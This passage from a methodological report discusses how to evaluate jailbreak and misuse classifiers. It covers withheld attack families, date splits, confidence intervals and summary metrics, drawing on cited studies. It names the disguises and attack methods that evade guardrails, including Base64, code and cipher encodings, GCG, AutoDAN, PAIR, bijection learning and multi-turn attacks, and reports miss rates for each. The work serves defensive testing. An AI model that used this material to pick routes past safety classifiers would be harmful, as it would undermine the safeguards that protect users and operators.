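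In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) disguised the same 100 harmful requests in three ways, so the subject matter stayed the same across attacks. Llama Guard missed 28% of the plain requests. It missed 50% when a template called SmartGPT split the request into pieces, 80% when Code Chameleon hid it in computer code, and 88% when it was encoded in Base64. The disguises must account for the increase, because nothing else changed. Yang and colleagues call all three attacks unseen because Llama Guard was trained on ordinary English text. That inference is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a search of the training data.

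### When probes meet new methods

Researchers who train their own detectors know what is in the training data. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and collected 10,800 attempts (10,500 attacks and, presumably, the 300 plain requests). They trained probes on five open models to predict from a prompt's activations whether the attack would succeed.

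When the test included the same methods as the training data, the probes were right more than 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two. Kirch and colleagues then withheld each of the ten most successful methods from the training data in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The probes did consistently better on only one model, a Mistral model without safety training.

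This is good evidence that different jailbreaks work in different ways inside a model. It is weaker evidence about misuse classifiers, because these probes had the harder task of separating attacks that work from attacks that fail, whereas a misuse classifier can flag both. A clumsy role-play prompt and a clever one may look equally suspicious to a misuse classifier, even though only the clever one succeeds.

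### A detector that caught almost everything

Some detectors do very well on withheld families. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026) describe one, AdvGuard, in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*. It protects a chatbot's hidden instructions from users who try to extract them. The researchers tested four attack families, withholding each in turn. AdvGuard caught 100% of the attacks in three families and 99.9% in the fourth, with no false alarms.

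Attacks in all four families send many related queries, because they search for a wording that works or try variations on one. AdvGuard links similar queries from the same session and looks for clusters that keep growing. A detector that has learned this pattern from three families will probably find it in the fourth, so the result is weaker evidence about new kinds of attack than it would be if the families differed in this respect.

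Other results in the paper support this explanation. A trained graph classifier makes the final decision, but on conversations mixed with attacks, a simple statistical filter that picks out unusually large clusters caught 100% of the attacks without it. If the filter is enough, it matters little which family was left out of the classifier's training.

The withheld-family test may also have been easy. In Nayan and colleagues' main experiment, where attacks were scattered through ordinary traffic, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of attacks from these same families and flagged up to 3.4% of legitimate queries. Withheld families would normally be harder to detect. But in the withheld-family test, the classifier received ready-made clusters, half of them attacks, and the legitimate clusters came from a single pool split between training and testing.

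AdvGuard relies on attackers making repeated attempts, which many ways of stealing hidden instructions require. Relying on a trait that attackers can hardly avoid is a good way to catch new attacks, but the 99.98% applies only to new attacks with that trait. It doesn't cover an attacker who succeeds on the first query or someone who copies a jailbreak template and uses it once. Nayan and colleagues say that AdvGuard isn't meant to detect jailbreaks in general.

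Readers of a result on a withheld family should ask what that family has in common with the training families. One way to check is to train the classifier on a single family and test it on each of the others. If it performs well on every pairing, the families probably share a trait, which the report should name. The report could then add a family that lacks the trait, such as a single-query extraction attack if the other families all use many queries.

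### New spoofs in the LivDet contests

Biometric testers have withheld spoof types for longer. In the LivDet-Iris contests, entrants submit detectors of fake or altered eyes. In 2013, entrants knew the properties of the spoofs used. *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* (Tinsley, Purnapatra and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2015 the organizers reserved some brands of patterned contact lens for the test, so the detectors faced new variants of a known type. In 2020 the organizers added types that no earlier contest had used.

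Those new types included eyes shown on a screen, prosthetic eyes and cadaver eyes. Das, McGrath and colleagues (2020) report in *Iris Liveness Detection Competition (LivDet-Iris)* that the best entry had a weighted average APCER of 59.10% across five attack types, with a BPCER of 0.46%. It rarely rejected a genuine user, but it accepted well over half of the fakes. Readers couldn't have seen this imbalance from the average of the two error rates alone, which is about 30%.

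The 59.10% figure is pooled over the five types, so we can't tell from it how much of the failure came from the new ones. The contest's history suggests that novelty caused much of the failure. Researchers have reached almost perfect scores on the older test sets, but errors have returned with each new set.

The 2023 contest shows that a family can seem known when it isn't. Most of its fakes were iris images from two recent image generators. A team from the Beijing University of Civil Engineering and Architecture had trained its detectors on many kinds of fake, including synthetic irises, but its best entry still missed about 95% of the generated images. Under a single "synthetic" category, these images would have counted as a known family, although they differed enough from the training images to evade the detector. A jailbreak tester could make the same mistake with a category such as "ciphers".

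### Splitting by date

A tester can also train a classifier on data from before a certain date and test it on later data. This follows the order in which a developer encounters attacks, and the tester doesn't have to decide where one family ends and the next begins.

Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a dataset for this purpose in *JailbreaksOverTime*. It contains 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate prompts from February to December 2023. Most of the jailbreaks came from a website where users voted for templates that worked. The researchers used archived vote counts to estimate which templates people would have used each day, then added harmful requests to them. The dataset is therefore partly simulated, but it follows changes in the popularity of real templates.

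A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week nearly eliminated this increase, even with the detector's own verdicts as labels. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the one that was not retrained.

Piet and colleagues then tested the retrained detector on two automated attacks that weren't in the dataset. It caught 9% of 1,600 prompts from AutoDAN and 12% of 1,200 from GCG. People had written all the jailbreaks in the dataset, and these changed gradually, so each week's new ones resembled those of the week before. The date split had mostly tested the detector on new variants of familiar jailbreaks. GCG dates from 2023, so a later cutoff wouldn't have helped unless the dataset included attacks like it.

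Training a detector on its own labels doesn't help it catch an entirely new attack family, because it labels the attacks it misses as harmless and then trains on them as examples of harmless text. Piet and colleagues instead used a monitor that takes a suspicious prompt, swaps in other harmful requests, and checks whether a model answers them. The monitor caught 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts. It works only after the model has produced a harmful answer, so it is better suited to finding new families than to blocking them.

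A strict date split also needs a base model that is older than the test attacks. The detector was a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta released in 2024, and all the jailbreaks were from 2023. The base model's original training data could therefore have included some of the later jailbreaks.

### How a novel family becomes a known one

An attack family stops being novel once results on it influence the classifier, even if none of its prompts enter the training data. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a classifier on the same 50 novel attacks and keeps the best. If every version has a true miss rate of 50% on such attacks, and their results vary independently, the chosen version will miss only about 37% of those 50 by luck. It would still miss about half of 50 fresh attacks of the same kind.

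This can happen in careful work. For three of its four models, *When Benchmarks Lie* chose which layer to read by comparing accuracy on the withheld datasets, so the reported results are probably a little too high. Such choices can greatly change the results on individual datasets. On Llama-3.1-8B, reading a different position in the prompt lowered the detection rate on one set of email attacks from 71% to 29% and raised it on HarmBench from 43% to 65%.

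Training on examples of a new attack can improve detection quickly. Yang and colleagues built a guardrail that updates itself when it meets unfamiliar prompts. For a typical new attack, it reached its best detection rate after two updates, while Llama Guard needed four with the same kind of training. A miss rate measured before those updates is a poor estimate of the classifier's performance afterward. The rate after the updates is also a poor estimate of how often the classifier will miss attacks from the next new family.

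A developer can avoid tuning the classifier to the final test by withholding attack families at two levels. With 12 families, the developer could set one aside and base all design choices on tests that leave out each of the other 11 in turn. They then test the classifier on the reserved family once, at the end. If they change the classifier in response to the result, they add that family to the known list, with the date, and reserve a different one for the next version.

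This uses up families quickly, and new ones are hard to find. A developer can make each family last longer by having an outside group hold the attacks and return only a miss rate. But even the miss rate reveals something about the attacks, so repeated testing will eventually tune the classifier to them.

### When the training data are secret

Outsiders usually can't retrain a commercial classifier or find out what it was trained on, so they can't run a leave-one-family-out evaluation. They can still measure how many attacks the classifier misses, but high and low miss rates support different conclusions.

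In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama Guard missed 71% of jailbreaks. A miss rate that high is a serious weakness whether or not its developers trained it on similar prompts. Prompt Guard 2 caught every password-extraction prompt, but its score doesn't show whether it learned to recognize such attempts in general or was trained on these public prompts. When the training data are secret, a low miss rate therefore shows only that the classifier currently catches the attacks tested.

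Outsiders can better measure performance on unseen families by using attacks written after the classifier's release. These prompts are certain to be new, although the attack method may not be. A newly invented method gives the best evidence, provided the tester keeps it private. Testing through the provider's service gives the provider a copy of every prompt, so an outsider should record the date of the first test and treat the family as possibly known from then on.

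A classifier's developer could also publish a list of the attack families in its training data and the date it stopped adding to that data, without releasing any prompts. The 2025 fingerprint contest, for the first time, supplied no training data and required entrants to say what they had used. Orrù and colleagues could therefore tell that the phone with the poor results was new to the detector, while the other phones weren't. The rule didn't make everything public, since two of the three teams listed internal datasets among their sources.

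Without such a list, an outside tester should mark a family's status as unknown rather than call it novel because it seems unusual. If the developer says a family was absent from training but nobody else has checked, the report can attribute the claim to the developer.

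## How many test prompts each family needs

The tester has to estimate the miss rate of each family, known or novel, from a limited number of prompts. If a classifier misses 1 prompt out of 20, the observed rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 24%. Each family's miss rate therefore needs an interval, whose width depends on the number of prompts.

### Intervals around a miss rate

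Most classifiers give the same prompt the same score every time, so the miss rate on a fixed list of prompts has no sampling error. The uncertainty is about the rest of the family, which includes every prompt someone could write with the same method. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for AI benchmarks in general. The trade news site Executive Gov summarizes it as "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" on a broader population of similar ones. Attackers will write new prompts, so the generalized figure is the useful one here.

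The textbook 95% interval for x misses in n independent prompts, with p̂ = x/n, is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

For 5 misses in 100 prompts, the textbook 95% interval for the miss rate is 0.7% to 9.3%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), whose approximation is accurate only for large samples. It fails when there are no misses, because the interval then has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small tests with known true rates. With 100 questions, the textbook interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

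They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 5 misses in 100, the Wilson interval is 2.2% to 11.2%. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defenses, uses Wilson intervals because several of its rates are close to 0 or 1.

A few prompts can expose a severe weakness, but showing that a miss rate is low takes many more. In the earlier example of an invented cipher, the classifier missed 18 of 20 prompts, which gives an interval of 70% to 97% for the miss rate. If the prompts are independent, the tester can conclude that most such attacks get through.

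### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier misses none of n independent prompts. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. With no misses in 100 prompts, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

The table gives the approximate number of independent prompts a tester needs to put this upper bound at a chosen level. The last column is for a tester who wants the bounds for 12 families to all hold at once, which requires more confidence in each bound.

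| Upper bound | No misses | One miss | No misses, 12 families together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 60 | 95 | 110 |
| 1% | 300 | 475 | 550 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,750 | 5,500 |

The rule helps interpret NIST's results for face spoofs. Ngan and colleagues report a miss rate of "0 ± 0" for the best algorithm on silicone masks. The ± figure comes from a bootstrap, which redraws the test results at random many times and measures how much the rate varies. If the original results contain no misses, neither does any redraw, so the ± figure is zero.

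If 0 means no misses, the upper bound on the true miss rate is about 1.4% for the 207 silicone-mask images and about 0.2% for the 1,417 images of printed or replayed photos. NIST also had 10 videos of silicone masks, and with no misses on those, the upper bound would be 26%.

Sample size matters just as much when there are some misses. In the evasion test, kakao-001 missed 13% of Type 1 attacks and 12% of Type 2 attacks. The Type 1 figure is accurate to within about 1 percentage point because it comes from 3,310 images. The Type 2 figure comes from 105 images and could be off by 6 points.

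### Prompts from the same template

These calculations assume that prompts' results are independent, but jailbreak prompts often share a template. A classifier will probably flag or miss most prompts built from the same role-play template, whichever harmful requests they contain, so 20 prompts from one template provide less information about the family than 20 from different templates. *Breaking the Assumptions* treats prompts as independent in its statistical tests, which is only safe if the prompts don't share much wording.

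Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish. For m prompts per template,

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. It is 0 if the template makes no difference and 1 if the classifier catches all or misses all of each template's prompts. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent prompts that would carry about as much information.

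With 15 templates, 20 prompts from each and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the 300 prompts provide about as much information as 45 independent ones.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Total prompts | Equivalent independent prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 20 | 300 | 45 |
| 15 | 200 | 3,000 | 49 |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 136 |
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 300 |

Filling the same 15 templates with ten times as many requests adds almost no information. The 15 templates can't be worth more than 15/0.3 = 50 independent prompts, however many prompts the tester writes. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes a similar point about AI agents, for which repeating a task many times doesn't reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between tasks.

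The assumed correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, compared ordinary standard errors with ones that allow for related questions. On MGSM, which has 250 math problems, each in ten languages, the adjusted error was 1.88 times as large. The standard error grows with the square root of the design effect, so 1.88² = 1 + 9ρ and ρ is about 0.28. The same calculation gives roughly 0.1 and 0.5 for two reading tests with several questions per passage. None of these is a jailbreak test, so testers should estimate ρ from their own results.

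Bootstrapping whole templates instead of single prompts can give a confidence interval that accounts for prompts sharing a template. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample any group of related items this way. The FIDO Alliance has a similar procedure for measuring how often a device rejects its owner. The laboratory resamples people first and then each person's attempts.

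These methods still need a reasonable number of templates. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that adjust for grouping. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, textbook intervals were too narrow on small tests with grouped questions, even when adjusted for the grouping. Only intervals from a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

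If the classifier misses nothing, ρ can't be estimated from the results. For 300 prompts from 15 templates with no misses, the upper bound on the miss rate is 1% if the prompts are independent. If ρ is 0.3, the bound is between 3% and 7%, depending on how differences between templates are modeled. If each template either always works or never does, the test amounts to 15 independent trials, and the bound is 18%. A report should give the number of templates beside the number of prompts so that readers can make this adjustment.

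Using more templates also covers more of what attackers could do. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) tested three templates for the same attack on a small open model. The share of requests on which at least one template worked was 19 to 28 percentage points higher than for the best single template.

### Bounds for several families at once

A 95% upper bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. If a tester calculates separate bounds for 12 families, the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by the number of families, giving a 99.6% bound for each. For a family with n prompts and no misses, this raises the bound from about 3/n to about 5.5/n. With 100 prompts, it rises from 3.0% to 5.3%.

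The tester needs the correction to claim that all 12 bounds hold, but not to bound the worst family's true miss rate. The highest of the 12 ordinary upper bounds is enough for that, because the worst family's own bound is at or above its true miss rate at least 95% of the time, and the highest bound can't be lower than that family's bound.

### Why the highest observed rate is usually too high

Suppose a classifier has a true miss rate of 5% on each of 12 families, and the tester runs 100 independent prompts per family. Some families will have more than five misses by chance, and the highest of the 12 rates will usually belong to an unlucky one. If F(k) is the chance that a family has k misses or fewer, the expected value of the highest count is

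E(max) = Σ [1 − F(k)¹²], for k from 0 to 99

This comes to about 8.8, so the highest observed rate would average 8.8% even though no family has a true rate above 5%. The highest observed rate would be at least 8% in about four out of five tests, and at least 10% in more than a quarter.

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes the same problem in measuring how unevenly a model performs across groups of people. In its simulation, the measured gaps were larger with 100 groups than with 10, even though the true differences were the same. A developer who tests 30 families will likewise tend to report a higher maximum than one who tests five, so comparing the two figures would penalize the more thorough test. Results for families with few prompts also vary more, so those families are more likely to come out highest by chance.

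The inflation is small if one family really is much worse than the others. If a classifier misses 90% of one family and 2% of the rest, chance won't change which family has the highest observed miss rate, and that rate will average about 90%.

### More prompts, retests and partial pooling

The most direct remedy is to test more prompts. With 1,000 prompts per family, the expected maximum in the example falls from 8.8% to a little over 6%. Testers can save effort by starting with 100 prompts per family and adding more only where the upper bound is still too high. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a similar method for language-model tests, which stops testing each group once its interval is narrow enough and concentrates on groups whose intervals are still wide. Added prompts should come from new templates wherever possible.

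The tester must set the stopping rule before testing begins. Someone who adds prompts until the miss rate looks acceptable will tend to report a rate that is too low.

Another remedy is to retest the apparent worst family on fresh prompts and use only the new results to estimate its rate. In the example, the retest would average 5%, because the luck that raised the family's first result doesn't affect the second. But a single retest may miss the family with the highest true rate. Suppose one family has a true miss rate of 8% and the other 11 have 5%. With 100 prompts each, the 8% family has the highest observed rate outright only about a third of the time. It's therefore better to retest the three or four families with the highest observed rates and publish both sets of results.

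Partial pooling instead adjusts the existing results by moving each family's rate toward the average for all families, with larger adjustments for families with fewer prompts. The adjusted rate falls between two extremes described in *SureMap* (2024), a method for estimating a model's performance on small groups. Separate rates are unbiased but unreliable for small groups, while a single pooled rate varies much less but is generally wrong for any group that differs from the average.

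A common compromise is the beta-binomial model, which *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) applies to benchmarks made up of several tasks. For x misses in n prompts, the adjusted rate is roughly

(x + sμ) / (n + s)

where μ is the average miss rate across families. The strength s is the number of prompts' worth of weight that the average receives, and the model estimates it from how much the families differ. The table uses μ = 5% and s = 50.

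| Misses | Observed rate | Adjusted rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 20 | 15% | 8% |
| 30 of 200 | 15% | 13% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 29% |

Adjusting 3 misses in 20 is reasonable if the families are similar, since a family with a true miss rate of 5% can easily have three misses. But adjusting 18 misses in 20 would be seriously misleading, because it makes a nearly total failure look moderate. Including such an extreme family when estimating s would produce a smaller value, so the 90% miss rate would move less. The adjustment can more easily hide a less extreme outlier with few prompts.

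Partial pooling also treats the families as interchangeable before the test, which is hard to defend when some are known and others are new. It can reduce the average error across families, but the error on the worst family matters most.

A report should therefore give the separate rates and use partially pooled ones only as a supplement. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial with five laboratory tasks, is a useful precedent because it used models both with and without partial pooling. If the two approaches disagree sharply about a family, the tester should collect more prompts from it. For jailbreaks, retesting is better than partial pooling because it adds evidence and new prompts are fairly easy to collect.

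### Minimum sizes in biometric testing

Biometric laboratories have fixed minimums, though these partly reflect how long it takes to make and present a spoof. iBeta's *PAD Testing* (2022) gives the sizes one laboratory used to test presentation attack detection (PAD). The table assumes that the laboratory divides its presentations equally among species, and the last column treats the presentations as independent.

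| Test | Species | Trials per species | Successes allowed | 95% upper bound for a species that just passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| iBeta Level 1, spoof detection only | 6 | 150 | 0 | 2% |
| iBeta Level 1, whole system | 6 | 60 | 0 | 5% |
| FIDO, 7% limit | 14 | 150 | 10 | 11% |
| FIDO, 15% limit | 14 | 150 | 22 | 20% |

iBeta's Level 2 test of spoof detection uses 750 presentations of five species and allows a success rate of 1%. If that limit applies to the total, all seven permitted successes could come from one species, which would then succeed in almost 5% of its trials.

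FIDO's limit applies to the observed rate, with no allowance for chance. A species with a true success rate of 10% would pass the 7% limit about 11% of the time. Even a product with a true rate of 5% on all 14 species would meet the limit on every one only about 14% of the time. The FIDO Alliance therefore expects vendors to aim well below its limits.

The 150 trials aren't independent either. With ten trials per spoof, a correlation of 0.3 would make them worth about 41.

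Measuring a rate accurately takes more trials than showing that it is low. ISO/IEC 19795-1, a standard for biometric performance tests, requires the number of attempts to satisfy the "Rule of 3 or Rule of 30 as appropriate" (quoted in Iyer, 2015). Under the rule of 30, a test needs at least 30 errors to give 90% confidence that the true error rate is within 30% of the observed one. For a family with a miss rate of 5%, that means about 600 independent prompts.

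For jailbreaks, 300 independent prompts per family would be a sensible starting point, because if the classifier catches all of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 1%. Writing 300 different templates is hard, and some families may not have that many. In that case, the tester should report the wider interval instead of adding more requests to the same few templates.

### Families outside the test

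These bounds apply only to the families that the tester sampled. A million prompts from 12 families would give precise miss rates for those 12 but no bound on the miss rate of a thirteenth. ISO/IEC (2020), in a standard for security evaluations of spoof detectors, states the same limit for untested types of spoof. It leaves them to penetration testing, where an evaluator searches for new weaknesses without trying to estimate a rate.

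Treating the families themselves as the sample doesn't get around this, because testers can't sample jailbreak methods at random any more than they can sample spoofs at random. Suppose none of the 12 families has a miss rate above 50%. If they were a random selection from all possible families, up to 22% of all families could still exceed that rate. Since they aren't, the 22% isn't a real bound.

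## Choosing the summary figures

A test of 12 attack families gives 12 miss rates, each with its own interval, but most readers will remember only one or two numbers, so the tester has to choose how to summarize the results. Four summary figures are common, and on the same test the highest can be more than ten times the lowest.

### One test, four summaries

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 prompts from four families.

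| Family | Prompts | Missed | Miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Role-play | 400 | 4 | 1% |
| Translation | 300 | 9 | 3% |
| Automated rewriting | 250 | 10 | 4% |
| Ciphers | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The pooled miss rate, the unweighted mean and the worst-family miss rate are all weighted averages of the last column and differ only in how much weight each family gets. The union is the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses in at least one family.

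| Summary | Weight on ciphers | Result | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled miss rate | 5% | 5.3% | What share of these test prompts got through? |
| Unweighted family mean | 25% | 17% | How often would an attacker succeed by picking one of the four families at random? |
| Worst-family miss rate | 100% | 60% | How often would an attacker succeed by using only the weakest family? |
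| Union | not an average | 60–68% | What share of requests would get through for an attacker who tried all four families? |

The union is a range because miss rates alone don't determine it. Suppose the tester applies each family once to the same set of requests. The union is then at least 60%, because that share gets through with ciphers alone, and at most 1 + 3 + 4 + 60 = 68%, if no request gets through in more than one family. If the families succeed independently, it is 1 − 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.40, or 63%. To find the actual figure, the tester needs a record of which requests got through in each family.

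Now suppose attackers start out with the same mix as the test, and a share q of them switch to ciphers. The real miss rate becomes

(1 − q) × 5.3% + q × 60%

The actual miss rate is 11% when a tenth of attackers have switched to the worst family, 33% when half have, and 60% when all have. The pooled miss rate will still be 5.3% if the tester reruns the same 1,000 prompts. The unweighted mean of 17% is correct when about 21% of attackers have switched, but there is no reason to expect that share. Only the worst-family rate is an upper bound on the share of attempts the classifier misses, however attackers move among these four families.

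### Three guardrails and six families

In *HE-Guardrail*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2026) built guardrails that work on encrypted prompts, so a server can block a jailbreak without being able to read it. The encrypted versions gave the same verdict as the ordinary ones 99.7% of the time, so the results mostly reflect the guardrails rather than the encryption.

Llama Guard 3 reads the prompt, and JBShield reads the activations of the guarded model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GradSafe uses gradients, which measure how the model's weights would have to change to make it more likely to comply. The table gives their miss rates.

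| Family | Attacks | Llama Guard | JBShield | GradSafe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IJP (handwritten jailbreaks) | 1,000 | 33.6% | 95.4% | 59.9% |
| GCG | 100 | 3.0% | 72.0% | 77.0% |
| AutoDAN | 100 | 21.0% | 46.0% | 4.0% |
| DrAttack | 100 | 39.0% | 52.0% | 42.0% |
| MultiJail (multilingual) | 315 | 37.1% | 97.1% | 91.1% |
| ActorAttack (multi-turn) | 600 | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.8% |
| Unweighted mean | | 38.7% | 77.0% | 62.3% |
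| Pooled | 2,215 | 50.0% | 91.4% | 72.6% |

Min and colleagues report the unweighted mean across attack families. Llama Guard's mean miss rate of 38.7% fairly describes its results on three families, but it missed only 3% of GCG attacks and nearly all ActorAttack conversations. Its pooled miss rate is 11 points higher because more than a quarter of the attacks came from ActorAttack.

Llama Guard is the best of the three by either average. But GradSafe missed far fewer AutoDAN prompts than Llama Guard (4% against 21%) and far more GCG prompts (77% against 3%), so an operator can't use either average to judge which guardrail is better against a particular threat. The worst-family rate doesn't help with that choice either, because all three guardrails miss almost everything in ActorAttack, but it does show that none of them can handle this kind of multi-turn attack.

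The guardrails also had different operating points. Llama Guard flagged 1.8% of 1,805 harmless prompts, while GradSafe flagged 0.17% and JBShield 0.06%. Llama Guard may therefore lead partly because it flags prompts more readily.

A bigger problem is that most of the attacks didn't work. Without a guardrail, only 2 of the 100 AutoDAN prompts got a harmful answer. GradSafe let one of those two through and Llama Guard blocked both, so GradSafe's advantage on AutoDAN came from blocking prompts that would have failed anyway.

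The published percentages imply that about 297 attacks across all six families worked without a guardrail. Llama Guard missed about 227 of these (76%), GradSafe about 294 (99%) and JBShield all of them. Llama Guard's average miss rate is 39% over all attacks and 55% over working ones if each family counts equally, but 50% and 76% if each attack counts equally.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* found a similar effect on Llama 2. An activation probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts, but the correlation between outcomes with and without the probe was 0.965, because the probe mostly blocked prompts that would have failed anyway. Such prompts should not be in the test, and no summary figure can correct for including them.

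### The worst family depends on the budget

The same study's guard model let through 3% of attempts from a genetic search and about 19% from an attack driven by a language model. The second figure was fairly stable across three repeats (22%, 17% and 19%), and the 95% intervals for the two attacks don't overlap.

The difference is even larger relative to the results without any safeguard. Without one, the genetic search succeeded 74% of the time and the language-model attack 22%. The guard stopped nearly all of the genetic search's successes but lowered the language-model attack's success rate only to 19%. A tester who used only the genetic search would have concluded that the guard was by far the best of the seven safeguards in the study, although the refusal-priming prompt did better against the language-model attack.

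For the guard, the mean over the two attacks is 11%, the worst is 19% and the union is 21%. The 19% came from the attack with the smaller budget, as the genetic search had 30 times as many tries. It is therefore best read as a minimum for an attacker with a larger budget.

An attacker who can carry out high-effort attacks can also use low-effort ones. The worst-family miss rate at each effort level should therefore cover the families at that level and all lower levels, so it never falls as effort increases.

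The budget can even change which family is worst. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, an attack that rewrites prompts beat DeepInception, a science-fiction template, by 32 percentage points on the small model Vicuna. The rewriting attack could draw up to 25 answers per request and DeepInception only one. When both were limited to five, rewriting lost by 50 points. (The change also cut rewriting from five parallel searches to one, so the limit may not explain the whole reversal.)

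Counting tries matches effort only roughly, because a try that calls a second language model takes more computation than one that reshuffles stock sentences. A report should also give computing time or cost if the tester has those figures.

### What the best variant leaves out

A worst-family rate usually comes from one version of each attack. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* argues that even the most successful version's rate understates the danger, because different versions succeed on different requests. It proposes reporting union coverage, the share of tested requests on which at least one version succeeds.

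The paper tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 harmful requests. The PAIR variants combined three instruction templates with one to three rounds of rewriting. In bijection learning, the prompt teaches the model a made-up code and then makes the request in that code. Its 36 variants differed in how many letters the code changes and how many examples the prompt includes.

| Attack | Model | Mean of variants | Best variant | Union |
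| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PAIR | Mistral-7B | 40% | 69% | 88% |
| PAIR | Qwen3-0.6B | 52% | 75% | 93% |
| Bijection learning | Mistral-7B | 16% | 81% | 100% |
| Bijection learning | Qwen3-0.6B | 7% | 52% | 85% |
| Bijection learning | Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 17% | 43% |

These are success rates against models with no separate classifier, but the same calculation works for a classifier's misses. On Llama-3.1-8B, a developer who fixed only the requests that the best variant broke would leave 26 of the 43 vulnerable requests unfixed.

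According to the paper, the best variant's success rate is the correct figure for the strongest single variant. But it understates what an attacker can actually do, because it leaves out the gain from switching to another variant when one fails.

The paper's argument is sound, but the gap between the best variant and the union comes from both the variety of the three templates and the number of attempts. PAIR writes a different prompt on each run, so rerunning the best template would also break some new requests. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* ran its language-model attack repeatedly with no safeguard in place. The average correlation between runs was about 0.30, which implies that a second run would raise the share of requests broken from 22% to roughly 35%. A tester could isolate the effect of variety by comparing the union of three templates with three runs of the best one.

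Like any result over repeated attempts, the union also accumulates judge errors. With a 1% false-positive rate and no real successes, 36 independent attempts would produce a union of 30%. That probably doesn't explain the Llama-3.1-8B result, because 24 of the 36 variants scored zero on all 100 requests. The judge could still have made more errors on the other 12, whose answers may have been more coherent.

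The union is most useful when several families each break a moderate number of requests. When one family dominates, as ciphers do in the worked example, the union adds little to the worst-family rate. The union is also hard to interpret without the number of tries, so a report that includes it should state that number and also give the union from repeating the best single attack that many times.

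### The case for averages

The worst-family rate doesn't measure performance on the other families. In the four-family example, the miss rates for role-play, translation and rewriting could all rise to 59% without changing the worst-family rate of 60%. The unweighted mean would rise from 17% to 59%.

An average is useful for comparing versions of a classifier on a fixed test. Suppose a retrained version has miss rates of 2%, 6%, 8% and 40% on four attack families. Its pooled miss rate rises from 5.3% to 6.6%, while its mean across families falls from 17% to 14% and its worst-family rate falls from 60% to 40%. The new version is safer against attackers who seek out ciphers but less safe against those who don't. A developer who looked at only one of these figures would see only one of these effects.

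Results from different times can't be compared directly if the test has changed. In the MLCommons benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe answers by an average of 19.8 percentage points in version 0.5 and 7.6 points in version 1.0. Maple and colleagues warn against treating this as progress, because the models, requests, attacks and judge all changed. The three smaller models in version 1.0 had an average increase of about 21 points, close to the version 0.5 average, so the choice of models may explain much of the difference. When a test has to change, the developer can run the old and new classifiers on both versions.

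Averages are also the right tool for estimating total harm if the developer knows which attacks people use. For N attempts,

expected harm = N × Σ a_f m_f h_f

where a_f is family f's share of real attempts, m_f is its miss rate and h_f is the average harm when such an attack gets through. With 10,000 attempts in the proportions of the worked example, 530 get through, and 300 of those are ciphers. If every miss is equally harmful, ciphers account for 57% of the harm with 5% of the attempts.

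The real shares are hard to estimate because developers see the attacks their classifier flags but may never learn of those it misses. In the example, the classifier flags 927 of the 950 attacks from the other three families but only 20 of the 50 ciphers. Ciphers are therefore only 2% of flagged attacks, and a developer who used the flagged shares as weights would calculate a miss rate of 3.6% instead of 5.3%. Dividing each family's flagged count by its block rate corrects this (20 / 0.4 = 50), but only for families that the developer has tested and the classifier sometimes catches. The estimate also becomes outdated once attackers change their habits.

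An average is least misleading when families have similar miss rates. *Guarding the Guardrails* analyzed a red-teaming challenge in which success rates for the seven main families ranged from 9.4% for encoding to 17.2% for data poisoning. If each family's rate had stayed the same, the pooled rate would have remained within that range no matter how participants divided their efforts among those families.

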